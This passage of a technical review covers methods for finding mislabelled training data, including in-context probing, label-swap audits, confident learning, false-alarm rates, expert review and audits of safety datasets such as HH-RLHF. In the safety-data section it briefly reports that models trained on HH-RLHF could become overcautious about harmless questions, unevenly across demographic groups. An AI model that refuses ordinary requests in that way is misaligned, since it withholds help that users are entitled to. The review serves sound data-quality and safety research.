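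The comparison with training also fails for self-influence, the quantity an auditor most needs. A small training step on a wrong label makes that label more likely. Showing the label in a prompt may not, because larger models in the label-in-a-haystack experiments often did not copy labels that made no sense. If a model does copy the label, its probability rises to nearly 1 from any starting value. A label that goes from 0.08 to 0.98 gains 2.51 in log-likelihood, almost equal to its original loss of 2.53. An in-context version of self-influence, which none of these studies tested, would then add almost nothing to the plain log-likelihood.

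### Similar rankings, similar models

Jiao and colleagues took 10 GPU hours to score Alpaca with Pythia-1B using in-context probing and 90 using the gradient product. They checked whether the faster ranking produced equally good training data. They grouped examples by probing score, made groups of the same sizes from the gradient-product ranking, and fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 700 random examples from each group. GPT-4 Turbo compared the fine-tuned models' responses with the original model's on 805 instructions.

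| Probing score of the group | Wins with probing | Wins with gradient product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Above 0.5 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Above 0.8 | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Above 0.85 | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 51.8% | 56.0% |

With 805 comparisons, chance alone can move a result by about three points either way, which could explain most of the differences between the two methods. But examples with the highest probing scores made worse training data than those with the lowest, and the examples that the gradient product ranked highest also did poorly. The top examples may do poorly because they are too similar to each other, but the experiment doesn't test this.

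These results support in-context probing as a low-compute way to select instruction data when the test examples resemble the training data. They don't directly show whether it can find errors, because neither Jiao and colleagues nor Li, Hui and colleagues checked how many low-scoring examples had wrong answers.

### When a model has already learned the wrong labels

Self-influence depends on the size of an example's gradient, which shrinks as the model learns the example's label. The two-parameter classifier was too simple to learn its wrong labels, so it kept giving them a probability of 0.1. A large network can memorise wrong labels. If the probability of a wrong label rises to 0.99, the factor of 0.9 in the example's gradient falls to 0.01, and its self-influence becomes much like that of a correctly labelled example.

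Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, propose a way around this called the *label-swap audit*. It uses the pattern of the gradient and ignores its size:

1. Compute the gradient for an example with its recorded label. Make every entry positive and divide by the total, so that the entries add up to one.
2. Average these patterns over all examples with the same recorded label, which gives one typical pattern for each class.
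3. Find the other class whose typical pattern is most similar to the example's, and recompute the gradient as if the example had that label.
4. Flag the example if its new pattern fits the new class better than its old pattern fitted the recorded one.

Suppose a gradient has the entries 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, and learning the label shrinks all three to a hundredth of their size. The pattern of relative sizes is still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real gradients don't shrink this evenly, but Li, Fan and colleagues found that much of the pattern remains. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" still activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, so its gradient pattern differs from those of correctly labelled dogs.

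The test used a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled 40% of the images. After 40 epochs (passes through the training data), two image networks had learned 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. Loss, gradient size and self-influence then separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of only 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for the gradient pattern. For one of the networks, the label-swap audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels with a precision of 0.97, while flagging images whose predicted label differed from the recorded one found only 1%.

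The results on text were much weaker. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on news articles with human labelling errors, and two of those models on three other datasets with 40% of the labels changed at random. The table compares the average AUC over these nine settings with one image network's AUC on the human CIFAR-10 labels.

| Score | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, final model | 0.757 | 0.564 |
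| Self-influence, final model | 0.747 | 0.556 |
| Label-swap, final model | 0.965 | 0.723 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | 0.934 | 0.760 |
| Loss after two epochs | 0.980 | not reported |

On text, loss and self-influence were only slightly better than chance. The label-swap audit beat every other score that used only the final model, but an AUC of 0.72 would still rank many correct labels near the top of a reviewer's list. On the news articles, the only text with human errors, TracIn did better (about 0.84 against 0.72 to 0.78). An auditor who has the saved checkpoints should use them. For the image network, even the plain loss from an early checkpoint beat the label-swap audit of the final model.

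### Retraining and the comparison with confident learning

Li, Fan and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained each network from scratch. Accuracy on clean test images rose in all 22 settings, by an average of 11.6 percentage points and by as much as 47. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points. The largest gains came from datasets with 60% of their labels changed at random, which few real datasets resemble. When human errors affected 9% of labels, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.3%, and when they affected 5%, it rose from 96.6% to 97.0%. The researchers did not retrain any models on cleaned text.

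They also compared the audit with confident learning in 11 of the image settings. Confident learning had the advantage of four extra training runs to produce its out-of-sample probabilities.

| Measure | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Average precision of the flags | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Estimated error rate, as a share of the true rate | 93% | 74% |
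| Test accuracy after removing flagged examples | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Time on one GPU | 23 minutes | 14 seconds for 5,000 examples |

The difference in AUC was not statistically significant. Confident learning did better when the errors came from one randomly chosen annotator per image, with an AUC of 0.981 against 0.900 for the label-swap audit. But its AUC fell to 0.691, against the audit's 0.935, when the researchers moved 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 to a similar class, such as another kind of tree. Consistent mistakes of this kind also misled confident learning on the letters and memos in RVL-CDIP.

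The label-swap audit needs the model's gradients, so an auditor can't run it through an interface that returns only token probabilities. It also needs a fixed list of classes, so it can't check free-text answers. For a dataset with 100 classes, it needs roughly 50 examples per class.

### Likelihoods from a model that has seen the labels

Log-likelihood is loss with the sign reversed, so these results apply directly to audits based on likelihood. If a company fine-tunes an assistant on a dataset and then uses it to score the same data, the wrong labels it has memorised will look correct. A high average likelihood would measure how well the assistant had learned the labels, whether or not they were right.

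As with labels memorised in pretraining, leaving the example out of the prompt doesn't solve this problem. Adding demonstrations may not help much either, since the model can predict the memorised label without them. No study here measured in-context scores from such a model, but shuffling the demonstrations' labels would show whether those labels still affect the scores.

The safest choice is a base model from before the fine-tuning, but models trained on separate folds or an early checkpoint also work. The language models in the label-swap experiments trained for 6 to 20 epochs, and a model that has seen each example only once may have memorised far fewer labels. After one epoch on the three text datasets with random errors, the label-swap audit flagged 40% to 47% of labels, close to the true error rate of about 40%. By the end of training, it flagged between 1% and 12% in most cases.

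An auditor who doesn't know whether a model was trained on the dataset can test it without demonstrations, comparing its accuracy on the dataset's labels with its accuracy on new examples labelled by the same annotators. If the model agrees with 99% of the old labels but only 85% of the new ones, it has probably memorised the old labels, and the auditor should score them with a different model.

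## When do the flags mislead, and how can an auditor tell?

A flag marks a disagreement between a recorded label and a model's prediction. The prediction depends on the demonstrations in the prompt and on what the model learned in training. Problems with either can leave wrong labels unflagged or cause correct ones to be flagged.

### When the demonstrations share a mistake

If most of the relevant demonstrations share a mistake, the model takes it as the labelling rule, and the audit flags the few correct labels.

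An audit can miss most of the errors when the same wrong label is repeated across a dataset. Larson and Leach found the phrase "image not available" on 494 scanned pages in RVL-CDIP, 375 of them labeled "advertisement". They trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for each of the 54 such pages in the test set. No category fits a placeholder, so all 54 labels are wrong, but an audit based on these classifiers would flag only the 11 pages that had other labels.

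*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a similar test with prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, read 32 labelled snippets from film reviews and then judged whether another snippet was positive or negative. The prompt contained no instructions. The researchers made a growing share of the 32 labels wrong and measured R1's accuracy on 100 snippets. The precision column below is a calculation that assumes an auditor flags every label that differs from R1's answer, and that the audited labels are wrong as often as those in the prompt.

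| Demonstrations with wrong labels | R1's accuracy | Precision of the flags | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | no errors to find | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 84% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 56% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | no correct labels to flag | 1,184 |

R1's predictions still depended mostly on what it had learned about sentiment in training when a quarter of the demonstrations were mislabeled, but they mostly followed the wrong labels when three quarters were. At that error rate, the flags would be less precise than random flags, 75% of which would be correct. Few whole datasets have that many errors, but one topic or one annotator's work can, and retrieving similar demonstrations would put those examples together in the prompt.

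R1 wrote the most when most, but not all, of the labels contradicted its prior knowledge. In one case it guessed that a snippet was positive if it contained an even number of e's. Unusually long or strange reasoning may therefore indicate conflicting demonstrations.

Adding more demonstrations from the same source doesn't reduce the effect of a mistake they share. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), GPT-J, an older model, tended to lose more accuracy to incorrect demonstrations as their number rose to 40.

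### When the model ignores the demonstrations

A model can also rely too heavily on its prior knowledge. Suppose a company's policy is to label every question about its unreleased products "unsafe", but an annotator labels one of them "safe" by mistake. A model that ignores the demonstrations will flag the correct labels and miss the mistake.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with prompts in which every demonstration had a flipped label. With eight correct demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of film-review snippets correctly. With eight flipped ones, it classified 47.4% correctly. A model that ignored the demonstrations would have stayed near 90%, its accuracy without any, and one that followed them would have fallen close to zero. Llama did neither, so its predictions would be almost useless for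 an audit in either direction. (The paper emphasises an "override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it is zero by definition.)

R1 followed flipped labels 94% of the time on the same kind of data. It had four times as many demonstrations and no instruction defining the task, so model size isn't the only difference. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters could learn flipped labels on some tasks. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* found the opposite tendency. Its models did better after entirely wrong demonstrations than after none.

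Since the behaviour varies so much, an auditor should test the model on the dataset being audited. Flipping every label in a copy of the prompt is a stricter test than shuffling the labels. If the model's preferences reverse, it is learning from the demonstrations. If they barely change, its scores mostly reflect prior knowledge.

### When the model has memorised the errors

An audit misses wrong labels that the model has memorised, which is a particular risk with public benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and found signs of memorisation for an average of 72.5% of the questions.

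OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how memorisation can hide a faulty example. The benchmark asks models to fix software bugs, but some of its tests check for details that the problem description leaves out. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for certain tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its tests because they knew the missing details, which would make the faulty task look sound to an auditor.

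*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) suggests a test for memorised labels, which it treats as evidence rather than proof of memorisation. After experts correct some of the published labels, the auditor checks whether the model's accuracy falls on those examples, because a model that had memorised the old labels would keep giving them. The corrected examples should come from a random sample or a full review. If the auditor found them through the model's own flags, they would be examples where the model already gave the old labels low likelihood, and the test would miss any labels it had memorised.

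An auditor may be able to recover the correct answer from a model's internal states even when its output is wrong. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on some false sums, such as "42+58=137", memorised them but still added other numbers correctly. Their internal states still contained the right answers to the memorised sums. *Overthinking the Truth* found that when the prompt contained wrong demonstrations, predictions read from an earlier layer were more accurate than the final output. An auditor with an open-weight model could compare an earlier layer's predictions with the final output, though neither experiment was designed to find label errors.

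### When a correct example is rare

A correct label can score badly because the model has seen too few examples like it. Li, Fan and colleagues measured this by running their label-swap audit on image datasets with no added errors. After two training passes, the audit flagged 1.3% of labels in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 9.0% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many images of each. After 40 passes, it flagged 0.2% and 1.0%, because the network had by then learned the harder cases.

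An in-context audit makes no further passes over the data. With 100 demonstrations and 100 classes, the model sees about one example of each class, so false alarms on rare classes may well be as common as they were early in training.

To check whether an example was flagged only because it is rare, an auditor can add a few trusted examples of the same kind to the prompt. Suppose "How do I kill a child process?" is flagged as wrongly labelled "safe". The auditor could add two other programming questions with violent wording, both correctly labelled "safe". If the original example's score rises, that suggests it was flagged because it was unfamiliar. When a message really is mislabelled, adding trusted examples of the same kind should lower its score further.

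### Stress tests of labelling without human labels

Canavan and colleagues deliberately built three such difficulties into datasets. They studied methods that label new data without human labels for the task, so they did not audit existing labels. Each method gave a statement a truth score, which the researchers compared with correct labels that the method had not seen. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and tested four groups of methods:

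- *Prompting* scores a statement by the log-probability of a positive answer, such as "True", minus that of a negative one. The prompt contained no demonstrations, randomly labelled ones, or bootstrapped ones, labelled by the model itself in earlier rounds.
- *Unsupervised probes* are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The researchers added "yes" and "no" to each statement and compared the activations. One method, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for a pattern that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Another uses the main direction in which the two sets of activations differ.
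- *Easy-to-hard probes* learn from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the same probe will recognise truth on harder tasks.
- *Combinations* trained one probe on both kinds of data, or pooled the scores of up to 256 probes.

As upper limits, the researchers also ran prompts and probes that used the correct labels.

The first difficulty was a distracting feature more salient than truth. For each of a set of school maths problems, the researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one, then added a feature to one of the two at random. In one version, the prompt included "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from that solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical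 tense by less than 2.

Naming the desired feature in the prompt often failed to make the methods label mainly by that feature. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except one type of probe ensemble produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On news-site comments, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, all methods except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness or more closely.

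The second difficulty was imbalance. The researchers took sequences of ten shell commands (typed instructions to a computer), some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were harmless, only the easy-to-hard probe separated harmful from harmless sequences with an AUC above 0.75, and only with the 70-billion-parameter model, where it reached 0.87. With the smaller model it reached 0.67. This probe's training labels came from the number comparisons, so it never used the unbalanced data. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On the maths problems, two of the unsupervised probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right.

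For the third difficulty, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the political claims middling scores. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths, with 50% meaning that scores were equally spread on both. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that judged the maths with an AUC above 0.8. Part of the problem was that some methods had learned to tell maths from politics. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

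All three problems apply to an audit that discards the recorded labels, generates new ones and flags every difference, but they apply less to one that keeps the recorded labels as demonstrations. If those labels are mostly right, they show the model that the professor is often wrong. If the professor also swayed the annotators, the demonstrations make the problem worse.

The auditor can also use the recorded labels to put equal numbers of each class in the prompt, which helps with imbalance unless a class is missing altogether. If every label is "harmless", for example, the dataset has no recorded example of harm to show the model. In that case, the easy-to-hard probe result suggests adding trusted examples from elsewhere, preferably with a large model.

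Overconfidence on political claims carries over most directly to audits, because those claims have no true answer even if the auditor keeps the recorded labels. The version with correct labels used a third label, "indeterminate", for such claims, and an auditor could do the same. The experiments didn't include fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about audits that train models on folds.

Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures may go unnoticed, since people would use such methods where they have no correct labels to compare against. An auditor is more likely to notice them, because experts can check some of the flags.

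### Why most flags may be false alarms

Suppose 1% of the labels in a dataset of 100,000 examples are wrong, and an audit flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 800 of the 1,000 wrong labels and 4,950 of the 99,000 correct ones, so about 14% of its 5,750 flags mark real errors.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic. In the test by Li, Fan and colleagues, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the labels on CIFAR-100 images with no added errors, but only 0.3% on CIFAR-10. In the table, the audit stays the same and only the number of wrong labels changes.

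| Wrong labels in the dataset | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 3.4% | 2,720 | 4,830 | 36% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 42% | 33,600 | 2,900 | 92% |

The last row uses the error rate from *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*. The same audit would have high precision on those logic datasets but low precision on a carefully labelled one, so precision on one dataset is a poor predictor of precision on another.

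A list with 14% precision is still useful to a human reviewer. At a minute per example, a reviewer could read all 5,750 flagged examples in 96 hours and find 800 errors, compared with about 58 in the same number of random examples. But automatically deleting everything flagged would remove six good examples for every bad one.

The false alarms also fall unevenly. If 2,000 of the correct labels belong to a rare group, such as messages in dialect, and the audit flags 60% of them, that group accounts for 1,200 of the 4,950 false alarms, and the rate for all other correct labels is only 3.9%. Deleting every flagged example would remove most of the rare group but few of the others, so auditors should check false-alarm rates separately for each class, topic and language.

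### An example of flags followed by expert review

The 2024 study *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, by Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, followed its flags with expert review and then retraining. The researchers used 640 examples from four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. Four language models, including GPT-4, answered four differently worded prompts without demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. When the average disagreed with the recorded label, two of the researchers judged the example.

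| Type of text | Models disagreed with the label | Label found wrong | Precision of the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

A little under half of the disagreements were label errors overall, but the share rose to more than two thirds when the models were over 95% confident. Pooling more models and prompts also made error detection better and more consistent.

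The two experts saw the examples in random order, without the recorded label or the models' answer. They agreed on only 75.7% of the examples at first and on 93.2% after discussion, so even expert judgement is an uncertain standard for the contested cases.

The study can't measure recall because nobody reviewed the examples on which the models and the recorded labels agreed. The researchers accepted those labels as correct, so any mistake the models shared with the original annotators remained. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93 on the corrected labels, but every correction replaced a recorded label with the joint answer of a group of models that included GPT-4, so the corrections could only raise that group's accuracy.

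### Reviewing flagged and unflagged examples

To find out what an audit misses, reviewers have to read some examples it didn't flag. Precision alone isn't enough. Li, Fan and colleagues give an identity that explains why:

share of examples flagged = true error rate × recall / precision

In the worked example, 5.75% of examples are flagged and 14% of those flags are right, so the true error rate multiplied by recall is 0.8%. That product is equally consistent with a 1% error rate at 80% recall and a 4% error rate at 20% recall.

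When errors are rare, the auditor needs a large sample of unflagged examples. Here, 200 errors remain among 94,250 unflagged examples, or about one in 470, so a reviewer who reads 300 will probably find none. By a standard rule of thumb, finding none in 300 means that up to 1% of the unflagged labels could be wrong. That would be 942 errors, which would put recall at 46%. Reading 3,000 would give a useful estimate. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where missed errors are more likely, would reduce the reading needed, as long as the auditor corrects for the uneven sampling.

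Reviewers who know that a model has flagged a label may look for reasons to reject it, so the auditor should mix flagged and unflagged examples and hide which are which. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), experts compared a model's label with the original in random order, without knowing which was which. They could also accept both labels or neither, which is useful when a category boundary is unclear. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* suggests a second review without the model's highlighting, to measure how much the highlighting influenced people.

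A check of this kind can show that an audit missed most of the errors. *LAMUS* (2026) describes a collection of sentences from Texas criminal cases. People re-examined every label that GPT had flagged, and the number of mislabelled sentences fell by nearly a fifth, which would leave about four fifths of the errors in place.

Even a random sample can miss consistent mistakes. Larson and Leach estimated RVL-CDIP's error rate from 16,000 training pages. When they later reviewed every page, they found a rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher, depending on whether they counted pages that fit several categories. Reviewers noticed some patterns only after reading whole categories. For example, some press releases were labeled "news article", but more were labeled "presentation".

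### Planted errors and second opinions

An auditor can estimate recall with less reading by planting known errors in a copy of the dataset. If the audit catches 150 of 200 planted errors, its recall on errors of that kind is 75%, give or take 6 points.

The planted errors must resemble real ones, because human mistakes are harder to find than random flips. On CIFAR-10, the label-swap audit of fully trained networks flagged 86% to 96% as many labels as were actually wrong when the errors were random, but 43% to 73% as many when the errors were human. Good sources of realistic errors are annotators' labels that the majority overruled and swaps between categories that people often confuse.

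An auditor also can't use scattered errors to test whether the audit catches a shared mistake. To test that, the auditor could relabel a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the examples on one topic with the same mistake, and see at what proportion the audit stops catching it. The DeepSeek-R1 results suggest that detection could fail suddenly somewhere in that range.

Rechecking the flags with a second model can reduce false alarms if that model makes different mistakes. Suppose a second audit has the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first one's. Of the 5,750 flags, it would keep 640 of the 800 real errors and 248 of the 4,950 false alarms, for a precision of 72%. If it repeated half of the false alarms, precision would be 21%.

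Models often share mistakes, as the 45 classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP did. Different language models are somewhat more independent. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, agreement between the four models was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.39 on the examples where their combined prediction differed from the label. Agreement between GPT-4's answers to differently worded prompts was higher, at 0.71. A second opinion from a different model is therefore more useful than one from the same model with a new prompt.

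### Retraining against random removal

An auditor can also remove the flagged examples, retrain, and compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random. This separates the effect of which examples were removed from the effect of having less data. The test labels need to be clean, or a model may score well by reproducing the dataset's mistakes.

Li, Fan and colleagues also used retraining to compare different lists of the same length. Across 11 noisy image settings, average accuracy was 85.8% after removing the examples with the highest loss and 90.2% after removing those flagged by label-swap. Wrong labels made up 75.3% of the images removed by loss and 93.7% of those removed by label-swap. On data with no added errors, the label-swap audit removed at most 1.2% of examples, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points. A few mistaken removals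 therefore did little harm on average, but accuracy on a rare class could still fall sharply without changing the average much.

Nahum and colleagues found that correcting or removing confidently flagged examples before retraining improved a fine-tuned text classifier by up to 4%, while the same changes to random examples brought no such gain. They averaged five runs, which matters because differences of a few points can arise by chance. But their test labels came from the model-assisted review, so some of the gain may reflect closer agreement with the language models.

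### Removing, relabelling or down-weighting

The best response to a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be right. The table compares different responses to all 5,750 flags in the worked example, assuming only two possible labels. Half weight means each flagged example counts half as much in training.

| Response | Wrong labels remaining | Correct labels lost or spoiled | Resulting error rate |
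|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00% |
| Remove | 200 | 4,950 | 0.21% |
| Switch to the other label | 5,150 | 4,950 | 5.15% |
| Give half weight | equivalent to 600 | equivalent to 2,475 | 0.62% |
| Expert review, if always correct | 200 | 0 | 0.20% |

Automatic relabelling is the worst choice here because each false alarm creates a new error. With two labels, it reduces the number of errors only if more than half the flags are right. Consistent with this, Nahum and colleagues found that switching labels worked better than removing examples at high confidence, where most flags were right, but worse when the examples were chosen at random.

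When there are more than two possible labels, the auditor also needs to know which one is correct. In the image tests by Li, Fan and colleagues, the audit suggested the right replacement for 39% to 93% of wrong labels, with a median of 73%. Sometimes there is no single correct replacement. Larson and Leach could assign a different category to only 1,166 of the 4,719 test pages with wrong or uncertain labels. Most of the others fitted no category, fitted several, or remained uncertain.

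Removing flagged examples doesn't require replacement labels, but it can delete the rare examples that would help a model most. Down-weighting keeps some of their influence. It makes sense when flags are uncertain and nobody has time to review them, though neither of these retraining studies tested it. The weight should reflect the flags' precision. If only 14% of flags are right, a flagged label still has an 86% chance of being correct, which hardly justifies a weight near zero.

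Contradictions need a different response, because the guidelines may not determine which label is right. Larson and Leach found that scanned bank cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages they first reviewed in RVL-CDIP. They wrote a rule that cheques belong under "budget", so that reviewers could label them all the same way.

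## How reliable are these audits on safety data?

Developers use safety data to teach a language model which requests to refuse and how to answer the rest. The data includes messages and conversations with harm labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Preference pairs record which of two replies an annotator preferred, refusals show the model how to turn down a harmful request, and red-team dialogues come from people trying to provoke harmful replies. Much of this material is offensive or dangerous on purpose, so harmful text alone isn't a sign of a bad example. The auditor has to check whether the model would learn the right behavior from the attached label or reply.

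### What audits have found

If annotators mark unsafe conversations as safe, a model fine-tuned on them may become harmful. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such mistakes in 11 datasets from well-known sources, including Jigsaw Civil Comments, Anthropic's harmlessness and red-team data, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Their framework estimates how trustworthy a dataset's labels are and identifies the likely errors. They found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of labels, almost twice the 3.4% average for ten popular test sets. The true rate could be higher, since this figure counts only the errors the framework found. Classifiers trained on the corrected data performed better.

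*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preference pairs, partly by hand. For the helpful part of the dataset, about 73% of the data, workers asked a model for help and chose the better of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two, with no definition of harm from Anthropic.

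The researchers read a random 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 preferred replies in the harmless part and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | What the preferred reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Talks nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request, or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority | 43.7% |

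The last figure may overstate the danger. The researchers accepted the workers' view of what was harmful, and some of the workers' "attacks" were silly questions, such as what someone would write in alphabet soup. Even so, seven of every eight preferred replies were poor examples of how to handle a harmful request.

Most of these labels may not be errors. A string of punctuation is less harmful than instructions for a crime, so a worker who preferred the punctuation followed the guidelines. A model trained on that choice may still learn that failing to answer is a good reply.

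Chehbouni and colleagues also found that prompts containing the words "Muslim" or "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset, while "American" and "old" were more common in the helpful part. Models trained on HH-RLHF could become overcautious about harmless questions, and more so for some demographic groups than others. An auditor could confirm every label and still miss this imbalance, because it is only visible across many examples.

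### Wrong labels and misread labels

A label that correctly follows the annotators' rule can still be wrong under the rule a developer has in mind. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) encountered this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* when they prepared two popular datasets for safety training. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify every reply as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. It classified 82.2% of the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected replies in HH-RLHF as safe. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 pairs, or 11.8% of the total.

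In PKU-SafeRLHF, the label marks the safer of two replies, which may still be unsafe. If one reply gives a vague tip about shoplifting and the other gives a detailed plan, an annotator should prefer the vague one. This becomes a problem when a developer reads "safer" as "safe". Readers can calculate how often each combination occurred, up to rounding, from Kumar and colleagues' percentages.

| GPT-4o-mini's judgement of the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
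|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply safe, rejected reply unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Preferred reply unsafe, rejected reply safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the bottom row contains pairs that are clearly the wrong way round on safety, and its figures are so small that mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could account for all of them. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 replies written by the trained models, but the researchers didn't report its accuracy on the datasets' own replies.

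The row for two unsafe replies may also contain some real errors that a yes-or-no judgement misses, because it can't show which reply is worse. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to hide a license plate in order to steal gas. The preferred reply engages with the plan, while the rejected one offers no help. That label looks wrong even if it is only meant to mark the safer reply.

Most of the discarded HH-RLHF pairs probably have nothing wrong with them. The harmless part of that dataset contains only about 42,000 pairs, so at least 7,000 of the 49,388 must have come from the helpful part. Annotators of the helpful part compared answers to ordinary questions, and both answers would normally be safe. This also helps explain why GPT-4o-mini found only 6.6% of the preferred replies unsafe, while Chehbouni and colleagues counted 43.7% as harmful. They read only the harmless part, and they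 expected the model to refuse.

Filtering out such pairs makes sense for a developer who needs examples that pair safe behaviour with unsafe behaviour. But the removal of 88% of pairs doesn't mean that 88% of the labels were wrong. Kumar and colleagues trained the models in their main comparison on the filtered pairs, so their results don't show how much the filtering helped.

### What a likelihood score would show

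An in-context audit may or may not flag a misread pair, depending on how the auditor words the prompt. Suppose reply A gives a vague tip about shoplifting, reply B gives a detailed plan, and the annotator preferred A. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Question in the prompt | Recorded answer | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is safer? | A | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Is reply A safe? | Yes | 0.04 | −3.22 |
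| Is reply A safe? (most demonstrations misread in the same way) | Yes | 0.70 | −0.36 |

The audit correctly doesn't flag the pair with the first question, but it does with the second, even though the annotator made no mistake. The third row is the most dangerous case. If about 80% of the demonstrations present harmful replies as safe, the model may adopt that rule, as DeepSeek-R1 tended to do when most of the film-review labels were wrong. The audit would then flag few examples in a dataset that trains a model to give harmful answers.

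Before writing the prompt, an auditor should therefore find out what annotators were asked. Scoring a sample without demonstrations also helps. If most of the preferred replies in that sample look unsafe, the auditor is more likely to have misread the label than to have found tens of thousands of separate mistakes.

Comparing the likelihoods of the two replies avoids having to decide what to call them, but it also produces false alarms. Kumar and colleagues trained several versions of three models on about 7,400 filtered pairs each. The trained models gave the preferred reply a higher log-probability than the rejected one in 83.5% to 90.6% of held-out pairs. An audit that flagged the rest would flag 9% to 17% of a dataset that GPT-4o-mini had just cleaned. The models' prompts contained no demonstrations, though the models had trained on thousands of similar pairs.

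### Finding unsafe examples by influence

Developers often screen training data with a safety classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, object that these classifiers take a lot of computation to train and cover only predefined categories of harm. They instead start from harmful behaviour and use influence methods to trace it back to training examples.

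A later version of this work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, uses gradients or the model's internal activations to compare training examples with a small set of known unsafe texts. Most tokens in an unsafe text are neutral, such as common words and harmless facts, and they add noise to the comparison, so the method reduces their effect in both texts. It filtered out jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and detected gender bias better than rival methods, most of which were based on safety classifiers.

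In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave influence methods a harder test, though they didn't include the denoised method. For each of three collections of unsafe data, they hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and gave each method 10 or 30 other unsafe examples as a reference. An even harder version added 66 to 121 examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. These refusals belong in the training data, but they contain the same kinds of request as the unsafe examples.

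The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three collections. A random ranking would score about 0.01. The influence methods here use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
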